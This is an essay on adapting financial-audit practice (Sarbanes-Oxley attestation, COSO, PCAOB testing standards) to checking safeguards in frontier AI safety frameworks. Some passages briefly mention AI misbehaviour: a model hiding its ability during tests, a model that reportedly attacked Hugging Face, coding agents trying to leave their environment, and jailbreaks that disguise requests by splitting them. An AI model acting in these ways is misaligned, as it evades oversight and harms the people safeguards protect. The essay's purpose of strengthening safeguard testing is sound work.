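# Management attestation and testing of controls in frontier AI safety frameworks

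## Internal control in financial reporting and what it lends to AI safety

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes on how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. It states what the developer intends to do, for instance that it will screen every request for help with biological weapons, or that only a handful of staff can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run elsewhere). Readers usually also want to know whether the screening ran last month on all the traffic it should have covered, and who checked. Accountants have worked for decades on how to tell whether financial controls operated as described, and much of the vocabulary now entering AI governance comes from them.

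METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies as of December 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the developer must add protection. All twelve contain some safeguards for deployment and some provision for accountability. California law now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, under Senate Bill 53.

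*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes developers that already commission external tests of particular model capabilities and safeguards and obtain standard security certificates. It finds little evidence that anyone checks organisational controls or compliance with the safety frameworks.

### Who signs what under Sarbanes-Oxley

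After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which assigned three separate jobs to the people who vouch for a listed company's accounts. All three concern internal control over financial reporting, which the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes as the controls that should give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable and follow accounting rules.

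Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the figures fairly present the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for the internal controls and give their conclusions from an evaluation of those controls no more than 90 days old. They must have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about any material weakness, meaning a control failing, or several together, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a serious error will not be prevented or caught in time. They must also have disclosed to both any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls.

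Under section 404(a), management assesses the controls once a year and publishes its conclusion as of the last day of the financial year. Under section 404(b), the outside auditor must "attest to, and report on" that assessment. *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act set up to supervise auditors, goes further and requires the auditor to gather evidence and give an opinion on the controls themselves. Management must confirm in writing that it did not rely on the auditor's procedures to reach its own conclusion. Investors therefore get two examinations of the same controls against the same criteria.

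Legislators and regulators have been more willing to waive the auditor's attestation than management's. The Act exempts smaller issuers and "emerging growth companies" from it, and in May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to exempt many more. Under the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework*, a company would need $2 billion of publicly held shares to become a "large accelerated filer", up from $700 million. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, writes in a comment letter that about 81% of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis could then forgo the auditor's attestation. Newly listed companies also could not become large accelerated filers for five years, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026). An AI developer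 that went public under such rules could trade for five years with its executives' signatures on its financial controls and no duty to obtain an auditor's opinion on them. Anyone designing a similar regime for AI safety therefore has to decide whether to require an outside opinion as well as executives' signatures.

Management and auditor need a common yardstick. The PCAOB requires them to use the same recognised framework, and the example in its specimen opinion is that of COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. COSO is a private-sector body founded in 1985 to study what leads to fraudulent financial reporting. It issued its framework in 1992, as the AGA's *COSO Components of Internal Controls* recounts, and revised it in COSO's *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* (2013). COSO divides internal control into five components:

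- The control environment is the set of standards, processes and structures on which the rest depends.
- Risk assessment means working out what could stop the organisation from meeting its objectives.
- Control activities are the actions that hold those risks down, such as approvals, reconciliations and restrictions on access.
- Information and communication means getting the right facts to the people who operate the controls, and getting bad news back up to those in charge.
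- Monitoring activities are the checks that the other components still work.

Nothing in that list is specific to accounting, and COSO offers its principles to all kinds of organisation and for every category of objective. The PCAOB's *A Layperson’s Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* distinguishes controls over a company's operations, its legal compliance and its financial reporting, and section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley concerns only financial reporting. A safeguard against the misuse of an AI model is an operational control and, increasingly, a compliance control. COSO's framework can therefore cover it, but the signatures that Sarbanes-Oxley requires do not.

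COSO's components do not specify who does what, so many companies assign roles using the "three lines" model of the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is the people who run the business and operate its controls. The second line is specialists in risk, security and compliance, who set rules and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines controls independently of those who run them and reports to the board. The outside auditor is not part of any of the three lines.

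AI developers have adopted parts of this arrangement. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five developers' frameworks with international risk-management standards. The standards distinguish top management, which is accountable for managing risk, from oversight bodies, which are accountable for monitoring how management does so. The frameworks often assign risk management to a named person or group, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. According to the memo, only some of them hint at a separate oversight function.

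### One payment control, from risk to signature

Suppose a manufacturer pays 40,000 supplier invoices a year. The risk is that it pays for goods that never arrived, because a clerk made a mistake or someone faked the delivery. Its accounts would then record a purchase that did not happen.

The company derives a control objective from the risk. The objective states the outcome a control must secure, specifically enough that anyone can see whether it holds. For example, a usable objective would be that every payment matches an order and a delivery record, and that someone other than the person who entered the invoice approves each payment before it is made. An objective like "prevent improper payments" is too vague to check.

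The control is the specific measure that secures this outcome. Here, software compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, and a supervisor then approves the payment under her own login. The software holds back any payment that fails either step.

Testing starts with the control's design. In a walkthrough, the tester follows a single invoice from its arrival to its entry in the ledger, using the same documents and screens as the staff and asking them what they do at each step. The tester does this to judge design effectiveness, which is whether the control would meet its objective if it ran exactly as specified. If the clerk who enters invoices could also enter delivery records, the design would be ineffective, because the supervisor would be approving papers that one person could have fabricated.

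If the design is sound, the tester turns to operating effectiveness, which is whether the control ran as specified every time it should have over a stated period. She samples payments from across the year and repeats the comparison for each, since under the PCAOB's standard asking the staff is never enough by itself. Of 60 payments, four from June carry the approval of a supervisor who left in May, because the clerk had kept using the supervisor's login.

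Someone then has to judge how severe this finding is. The PCAOB accepts that an effective control can show some deviations. It also has auditors grade a deficiency by what it could have let through, so the fact that all four invoices were genuine does not make the finding less severe. The monthly bank reconciliation does not reduce the severity either, because it would reveal a payment missing from the ledger but not a false invoice that the clerk recorded correctly. If enough money moved under the old login, the company has a material weakness.

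The executives must tell the auditor and the audit committee about the weakness by the time they certify the next quarterly report. Suppose the company closes the old login in August, a new supervisor takes over, and every payment that the tester examines from September to December passes. Management can then state in the annual report that its internal control was effective as of December 31. The auditor has seen the repaired control run for long enough to give the opinion that the company "maintained, in all material respects, effective internal control over financial reporting" on that date. If the weakness had still existed on December 31, management could not have called its controls effective, and the auditor would have had to issue an adverse opinion.

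A company can receive a clean annual opinion even if a control failed throughout June. The summary of COSO's original framework, *Internal Control Integrated Framework*, describes control as a process and its effectiveness as a condition of that process at one or more points in time. The opinion also covers the company's controls as a whole, and the auditor need not collect enough evidence to support a conclusion about each one. Someone who wants to know whether a particular safeguard ran last month would need a statement that names the safeguard and covers a period of time. Even a control that never failed would leave some residual risk, which is the risk that remains with controls in place. For example, a clerk, a warehouse worker and a supervisor who conspire can defeat the payment control without breaking any rule the software enforces.

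The chain carries over fairly easily to an AI safeguard. For the risk that a user obtains serious help in making a pathogen, the objective might be that the developer blocks requests of a defined kind on every route by which customers reach the model. The control might be a classifier, a second model that screens the traffic. A test of design would check whether the classifier recognises such requests, and a test of operation would check whether it was switched on for all the traffic, all month. A tester who discovered one customer connection that bypassed the classifier would have a finding much like the borrowed login. An executive could sign for the result, and an outsider could examine it.

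### Two words with two meanings

In AI safety, the word "control" has a second meaning. The field of AI control studies how to use a model safely even if the model is trying to subvert the precautions around it, for example by having a weaker but more trusted model review its work. In auditing, a control is any specific technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or corrects an unwanted event. A lock on a server room is a control in this sense, even if it has nothing to do with a model subverting precautions. If a developer adopts a monitoring protocol from AI control research, the protocol becomes one of the company's controls and can be tested like the others.

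"Attestation" causes more trouble, because its loose meaning suggests an independence that may be absent. Accountants reserve the word for a report by an independent practitioner on something for which another party is responsible. Sarbanes-Oxley follows this usage, so executives "certify", management makes an "assessment", and only the auditor "attests". Elsewhere, people use "attestation" for any signed declaration. In this wider sense, management attestation is a signed statement by responsible executives that defined controls met defined criteria at a date or over a period, and it comes from the party with the most to gain from being believed. Assurance is a conclusion by someone other than the person responsible, based on evidence and stated criteria. "Reasonable" assurance, the level in a Sarbanes-Oxley audit, rests on more evidence than "limited" assurance. A developer whose chief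 executive signs a safety statement has given a management attestation but has not obtained any assurance by doing so.

### Where financial accounts are an easier case

Financial reporting has settled criteria. Accounting rules determine what counts as a purchase, and COSO describes an effective system of control, so management and auditors apply the same criteria even when they disagree. AI developers mostly write their own criteria. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks often do not state explicitly how the company defines risk, why it chose a given threshold, or how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. The international standards are clearer on these points, but they are often abstract, and their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind. An executive could truthfully attest that the company met its criteria even if they were so loose that the company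 could not fail them.

Financial controls can also be tested by sampling from a list. A tester can draw a sample from the manufacturer's ledger of 40,000 payments and infer something about the rest. Some AI safeguards closely resemble this, because every request for access to model weights and every decision to release a model can leave a record. Safeguards against misuse are harder to test this way because, although a developer may have a log of every request that reached its classifier, no one has a list of the dangerous ones. The requests that matter most are those disguised well enough to pass. An auditor can usually cap an overstatement at the recorded amount, but a missed request for help with a pathogen has no recorded amount or other natural unit for measuring the size of the failure.

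The last difference is that people who want to get round AI safeguards learn from experience and share what they learn. Accounting has adversaries too. The PCAOB tells auditors that controls usually run a higher risk of missing fraud than of missing honest error, and has them look for ways in which senior managers could override the controls. But most wrong invoices are honest mistakes, which do not become harder to catch over time. Gomez and colleagues rate assurance about a developer's safety work as decaying quickly for tests of the model's own behaviour, because new ways of tricking it keep appearing, more slowly for access controls and monitoring systems, and most slowly for governance. An invoice correctly matched to a delivery record in March is still correctly matched in December, but a classifier's success against every attack its testers knew in March is weak evidence of how it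 will handle December's attacks.

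## Mapping risks to controls in published safety frameworks

Anyone who tests a safeguard, or signs for it, has to know which risk it serves and how strong that risk requires it to be. A map from risks to controls holds this information, and a complete one has eight links. Here they are for the risk that a novice makes a pathogen with a model's help:

1. The harm is an outbreak that kills thousands of people.
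2. The pathway is the route to that harm. A person with basic laboratory training asks the model to fix the steps that would otherwise have defeated him. Theft of the model's weights is a separate pathway to the same harm and needs other controls.
3. The capability threshold is the point at which a model would make this pathway appreciably easier.
4. The control objective, as in the earlier example, is to block such requests on every customer route to the model.
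5. The control is the classifier that screens the traffic.
6. The indicator is a measurement that shows whether the control is strong enough, such as the share of expert testers' attempts that get past it.
7. The residual risk is the chance of an outbreak that remains with the classifier running.
8. The acceptance decision is a named person's judgement on whether this residual risk is below a limit that the company set beforehand.

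If a company never set a limit on acceptable risk, it accepts the remaining risk simply by declaring it acceptable, whatever its level, and nobody can show that the decision was wrong.

### Indicators of risk and indicators of control

Two of the links need measurements, which Campos and colleagues (2025) named key risk indicators and key control indicators in a risk management framework for AI that borrows from aviation, nuclear power and banking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses the same terms. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. Their thresholds are paired, so if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own.

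In a hypothetical example, a company sets a risk threshold of 35% for the share of laboratory tasks that novices can complete with its model's help. Novices complete 15% of the tasks with an internet search and 40% with the model. Because the model crosses the threshold, experts the company hires to attack its safeguards must obtain usable help in no more than one attempt in 200. If they succeed in one attempt in 50, the company has to strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back.

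Campos and colleagues want the company to justify the figure of one in 200 with a risk model that shows why meeting the control threshold keeps residual risk below the company's risk tolerance. Risk tolerance is the most risk the company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. They also want the thresholds to include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and they want the company to pause development or deployment if it cannot meet the control threshold.

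The risk indicator can be too low if a model hides its ability during tests, and the control indicator can overstate how well the controls work if the testers are less skilled than real attackers.

### Kinds of control

Auditors sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops the unwanted event, a detective control reveals that it has happened, and a corrective control limits the damage or repairs the weakness. In October 2024, Anthropic described planned safeguards that include all three types. The description is non-binding and remains on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Classifiers would screen prompts and answers in real time, rescoring each answer as the model wrote it so that they could intervene before it was complete. Slower and more expensive classifiers would examine the traffic afterwards. When these classifiers or an outside researcher found a new jailbreak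 (a way of phrasing a request so that the model breaks its rules), staff would patch the weakness and retrain the classifiers.

The distinction affects how effective a control is against a given pathway. An alert that arrives an hour after a model has supplied complete instructions for a weapon can get the account closed, but the user still has the instructions. The same alert might be quick enough to stop someone who needs the model's help every day for three months.

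Controls also differ in how much they cover. A classifier protects one model or one route to it, but much of Anthropic's 2024 list applied to the whole company: several people would have to authorise access to model weights, production software would go through code review, an Executive Risk Council would oversee the security programmes, and decoy files resembling model weights would alert staff to intruders. A company-wide control can appear in the risk maps of many models, which reduces the testing needed but also means that its failure weakens the protection of all those models at once.

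### What three controls let through together

Anthropic described its planned safeguards as layers, each meant to catch what the earlier ones missed. Layers give more protection when they fail independently of one another.

Suppose a developer puts three controls between a malicious user and a dangerous answer. The model's refusals let through 10% of attempts, a classifier lets through 20%, and a check on the account holder lets through 30%. If the failures are independent, getting past one control makes an attempt no more likely to get past another. The share of attempts that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6%.

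Now suppose that 5% of attempts come from people who know how to disguise a request, for instance by splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. The disguise gets past both the refusals and the classifier 90% of the time, and the account check lets through 30% of these attempts. Successful attempts by these people make up 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 1.35%, of all attempts. Successful attempts by everyone else make up 0.95 × 0.006, or 0.57%. The total is about 1.9%, more than three times the original estimate, and the skilled 5% account for 70% of it.

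Testing each control on its own would not expose the problem, even if every test were accurate. If the disguise defeats the refusals and the classifier in the same attempts, the refusals fail in 14% of all attempts and the classifier in 23.5%. Multiplying those rates together with the account check's 30% gives just under 1%, about half the true rate. Only a test that sends the same attempts through all three controls would measure the true rate.

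The overlap also changes which repair is most worth making. If the failures were independent, halving the refusals' failure rate on ordinary attempts would halve the total. Here it would only reduce the total from 1.9% to about 1.6%, because skilled users would still get past the refusals as often as before. Halving the account check's failure rate would still halve the total.

A map therefore has to record what could make several controls fail at once, as well as what each control does. Layers may share training data. In Anthropic's 2024 plan, the monitoring system, the bug bounty programme and the red teams (people who attack the company's own safeguards to find weaknesses) would all supply examples for updating the real-time classifiers. An attack missing from all of those sources might get past several layers. Layers can also share an exemption. If a developer switches off its classifiers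 for customers it trusts, someone who steals a trusted customer's login gets past both the account check and the classifiers.

### One biological risk in four documents

The three leading developers' frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice all cover the risk of chemical and biological weapons, so it is a fair basis for comparing how fully each document maps a risk to controls.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective July 8, sets its first threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It covers two pathways, misuse of Anthropic's products and theft of the weights. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers at least as robust as its original "Constitutional Classifiers",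 access controls for trusted users exempt from those classifiers, red-teaming, bug bounties and security measures.

The control objective is in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this objective continuously but does not guarantee it, since attackers adapt. The comparison with the original classifiers is the closest thing to a control indicator, and it is usable because a tester could run the same attacks against both versions. But Anthropic does not connect the comparison to an attacker success rate or a level of risk.

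The later steps of the mapping are in the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report lists the safeguards in place on a stated date, discusses how well they work, and analyses the remaining risk from each threat. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the report or to disclose noteworthy deviations, so a tester has a dated description to check the practice against. The mapping is incomplete at the decision to accept the remaining risk, because Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify that risk but does not say in advance how much would be too much.

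OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists thresholds, risks and responses together in a table. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. The associated risk is more frequent attacks by non-state groups. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI requires misuse safeguards and security controls that meet a "High standard". An appendix gives illustrative safeguards and ways to assess them. The Safety Advisory Group recommends what is needed, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

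The indicator is the weakest part because the table doesn't say what level of protection a "High standard" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not mention a level of assurance, so the framework is not much of a commitment.

The table lists no controls for the higher "Critical" threshold. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This rule covers cybersecurity as well as biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, designated the company's Astra model as the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was still rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

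OpenAI did describe new controls that August, after one of its models attacked the platform Hugging Face, and it kept work on Astra paused until that work met a stricter security standard. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* lists sandboxing, network isolation, continuous security testing and a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Anyone with the logs can check whether the system meets the 30-minute target, which makes it the kind of indicator the table lacks. However, the 30 minutes start at detection, so a system that detected only one incident in ten could still meet the target every time.

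Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) follows the chain most closely, with sections on identifying risks, assessing the inherent risk before safeguards, mitigating it, assessing the residual risk and deciding whether to accept it. A model reaches the biological threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". A lower "alert threshold" is meant to flag models that may reach the main threshold before the next full assessment, and works much like a key risk indicator.

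To protect against theft of model weights, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to level 2 of a scale by the research organisation RAND. The company adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its concrete measures, so the level sets a control objective without specifying the controls. For misuse, the safeguards may include safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and jailbreak patching. Staff test the robustness of these safeguards and estimate the residual risk, and they add a safety case once a model has reached the threshold.

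In Google DeepMind's framework, too, the mapping from risks to controls breaks down at the acceptance decision. Google DeepMind considers its safeguards adequate if they have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level", but does not define that level. It may take into account that another company's model has the same capability with weaker safeguards, and it may accept lower security for the weights if that matches what others apply to similar models. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards can weaken collectively when several developers measure risk against each other. Google DeepMind also does not name the person or committee that decides, referring only to "the appropriate governance function". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new security level but calls the governance section thin.

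The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to set out much of the chain from risks to controls. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of models that pose systemic risk can sign the Code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, and that signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The framework must define measurable tiers of risk and describe how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each such model before putting it on the market. For biological risk, which every signatory must assess, the report must describe the safeguards and their limitations, justify the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, and state the conditions under which that justification would fail.

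An appendix to the Code lists security objectives, such as protecting unreleased weights, with measures for each. A signatory may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. For misuse, the Code calls for safeguards that withstand deliberate attack and gives examples. Each signatory still chooses its own risk tiers and acceptable level of risk. It sends the full report to the AI Office, and the public may see a summary at most.

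Two of the companies address these legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Anthropic has had a Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025. A tester may therefore have to combine a voluntary policy, a compliance document and the latest report on the model to trace one risk from harm to acceptance.

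### Twelve frameworks, scored

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks to measure how much of this kind of content they contain. They used 65 criteria derived from Campos and colleagues, in four equally weighted groups. Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

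Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had for each criterion would score 54%, which the study calls the "peer ceiling".

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
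| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance and both kinds of indicator, has the lowest ceiling. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This is consistent with the gaps in the frameworks described above. A company would find much less to copy from its rivals on tolerances and indicators than on governance.

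No company scored above 10% on finding kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed, and companies' safeguards against loss of control over a model were mostly research plans. Scores for modelling risk pathways varied. Meta scored highest, at 41%, because its framework sets out concrete threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome. No company published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified.

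A score of this kind rates only the published document, so a company loses marks for leaving good practice unpublished but not for breaking its own promises. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The criteria also give credit for having a process, whatever its quality, so a capability threshold set far too high still earns credit. Other raters also count safety research and model cards, and reach different rankings. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

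The scorers also had a stake in the criteria. Siméon Campos is an author of both the study and the framework behind its criteria, so a low score partly means that a company organises its policy differently from how he recommends. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check it. The finding that no company defines its risk tolerance well does not depend on the weights, and readers can easily confirm it from the frameworks.

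Some of the scores apply to texts that have since been replaced. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The new policy would probably gain marks on residual risk for its Risk Reports and lose some for dropping the commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Google DeepMind replaced version 3.0 of its framework with version 3.1 in April 2026, adding the higher security level and a tier for significant but less than severe harm. OpenAI's rewrite would replace its April 2025 text.

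### Whether to name the controls in advance

Anthropic's early policies specified controls in more detail than its current one does. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version matched capability levels with required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic now considers a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid". It prefers to state what kind of argument a developer should make about the risk and which attackers it should cover.

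Anthropic's experience gives some support for flexibility in safety frameworks. When it reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and that the delay had improved them. It had also replaced a placeholder test with one it thought stronger, then noticed that the policy could be read as forbidding the change without an amendment. It concluded that fixed three-month intervals led staff to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. Google DeepMind says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them when a model reaches the threshold, based on the threats at that time.

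Anthropic also has a reason for not binding itself, as distinct from not being specific. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. So it now commits to delay when it has a significant lead with a highly capable model or when its competitors have strong safety measures. Holden Karnofsky, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied in effect that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that the change broke those promises.

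Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is young, but they object that a developer who picks safeguards late also implicitly decides how much risk is acceptable. Outsiders cannot examine that decision before the risk arrives, or tell a justified change from a weakening. Abilities can also arrive before the safeguards are ready, which is an argument for deciding early. OpenAI's rule for Critical models shows both the merit and the drawback of waiting. Its instruction to halt is at least a clear default, but the rule left OpenAI to settle its requirements while it was assessing Astra, when every week of delay had a downside.

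The case against rigid lists is persuasive for the choice of control, since nobody in 2023 could have specified the right classifier for 2026. It is much less persuasive against fixing the control objective, the indicator and the limit on residual risk. A developer could commit now to holding expert attackers to no more than one success in 200 attempts, and decide later what combination of training, classifiers and account checks will achieve it. The commitment would also have to cover how the company renews the test behind the indicator, because a set of attacks that was hard last year may be easy this year. The limit on residual risk is harder still to set, because there is little data from which to estimate the probability of an AI-assisted outbreak, and an exact figure might give false comfort. But even a rough limit would let outsiders notice if the company later raised it.

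Once a model is in use, its developer knows which controls are running, so uncertainty about the future is no longer a reason to leave them unnamed. Anthropic's Risk Reports already list the controls in place as of a given date. The public version of such a list should omit details that would help an attacker, but a tester bound by confidentiality can see all of it.

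## Testing whether a control works

A tester can use a Risk Report that lists a developer's safeguards on a given date to identify what to check. For each safeguard, the tester has to check both whether the design is effective and whether the company follows it consistently, because a safeguard can pass one check and fail the other.

### Design and operation

Suppose a developer's classifier flags suspicious accounts, and a trained reviewer must read each flagged conversation within 24 hours and close the account if the user wants help with a weapon. To test the design, the tester gives the reviewers 50 prepared cases, and they decide 49 correctly. A day's delay is tolerable because such a user would need the model's help for months, so the design is effective. But she finds in the December records that the control failed in operation. While half the reviewers were on holiday, 310 of 2,400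 flags waited more than a week, and a temporary worker with no training closed another 90.

Suppose a developer runs its coding agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) under a monitor that emails an alert whenever an agent tries to leave its permitted environment. All 140 alerts last quarter arrived within the specified 30 minutes, so the control operated as specified. But it could not have met its objective, because the alerts went to a mailbox whose readers have no authority to stop an agent.

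Both tests in the PCAOB's standard AS 2201 consider the authority and competence of the person performing the control. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitoring system for its Astra models pages people who can stop the workload. As described, this closes the gap in the second example.

A walkthrough is ordinarily enough to judge the design of a payment control. To judge the design of a classifier, testers have to attack it, because they can't tell from its specification, or from following one request through the system, which disguised requests it would recognise. Red-teaming an AI safeguard is therefore mostly a test of design. Even if a classifier withstands a thousand hours of attack, that result doesn't show whether it was running on a particular day.

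Most published evidence concerns the design of controls. A technical report from the research organisation GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, finds that current evaluations mostly examine model-level safeguards and do not fully cover other safeguards, including access controls and monitoring after release. It also finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

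### Four ways to gather evidence

Auditors test operation with four procedures, which the PCAOB ranks by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Applied to the account reviews, from weakest to strongest, they look like this:

- Inquiry: the tester asks the reviewers how quickly they read flags and what they do with them.
- Observation: she sits with them for an afternoon and watches.
- Inspection: she reads the tickets, with their times and the names of the people who closed them.
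- Reperformance: she takes 60 closed flags, reads the conversations without looking at the decisions, makes her own, and compares.

The PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence that a control is effective. People may answer dishonestly or not know what happened. The head of the review team may describe the written procedure in good faith because she was away in December and did not see whether her team followed it. An engineer may not know that a software update cut one group of customers off from the classifier. Observation is also limited, because people take more care when someone is watching. The one exception to the rule on inquiry is for extending earlier test results. If an auditor tested a control in September and the risk that it has since stopped working is low, asking may be enough to cover the months to December.

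Reperformance also works on a classifier. The tester runs stored requests through the version that was live when they were made and compares the results with the logged ones. The developer therefore has to keep old versions and logs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its report on frontier mitigations that logs help find what real-time detection missed, but that users may not want a company to retain their conversations. Deleting conversations quickly protects users' privacy but makes it harder for the developer to show that its safeguards ran.

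The greater the risk associated with a control, the more evidence the auditor needs. AS 2201 defines this as the risk that the control is ineffective and the risk that, if so, a material weakness would result. The auditor considers factors such as how often the control operates, how much judgement it takes, whether the people who run it have changed, whether errors have occurred before, and how far it depends on other controls. The auditor can skip testing a control whose failure could not lead to a material error.

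Some of the PCAOB's more detailed rules suit AI safeguards well. An auditor needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works, so one unscreened customer connection can be enough to show failure. Tests spread over a long period give better evidence, as do tests close to the date of management's assessment, and the auditor has to balance the two. The auditor also varies the timing and mix of tests from year to year so that nobody can prepare for them.

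Two other rules need more care when applied to AI safeguards. The PCAOB generally treats an automated control as less risky than a manual one if the company's general controls over its computer systems work. That is reasonable for software that compares an invoice with an order, because it applies the same rule to every invoice. A classifier is automated too, but its success on one request is weak evidence about a request with different wording. Under AS 2201, an auditor also doesn't have to test redundant controls unless redundancy is a control objective. Redundancy is usually an objective of layered safeguards, so the tester has to test the layers, including how they fail together.

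AS 2201 has only one sentence on the number of trials, which states that more extensive testing gives more evidence. The PCAOB's earlier standard, from 2004, had an appendix with examples of how much to test. Testers of AI safeguards have to calculate the number of trials themselves.

### What a clean sample can show

Let *p* be the share of cases in which a control fails. If a tester draws *n* cases at random and independently, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She then asks how large *p* could be before a clean run became implausible. If she calls anything below a 5% chance implausible, she solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and gets

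*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a control works in all *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is close to 3 divided by *n* for large samples. If the true rate were higher than this bound, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. A single failure in the *n* trials would raise the bound by more than half.

| Random trials | Upper bound, no failures | Upper bound, one failure |
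|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% |

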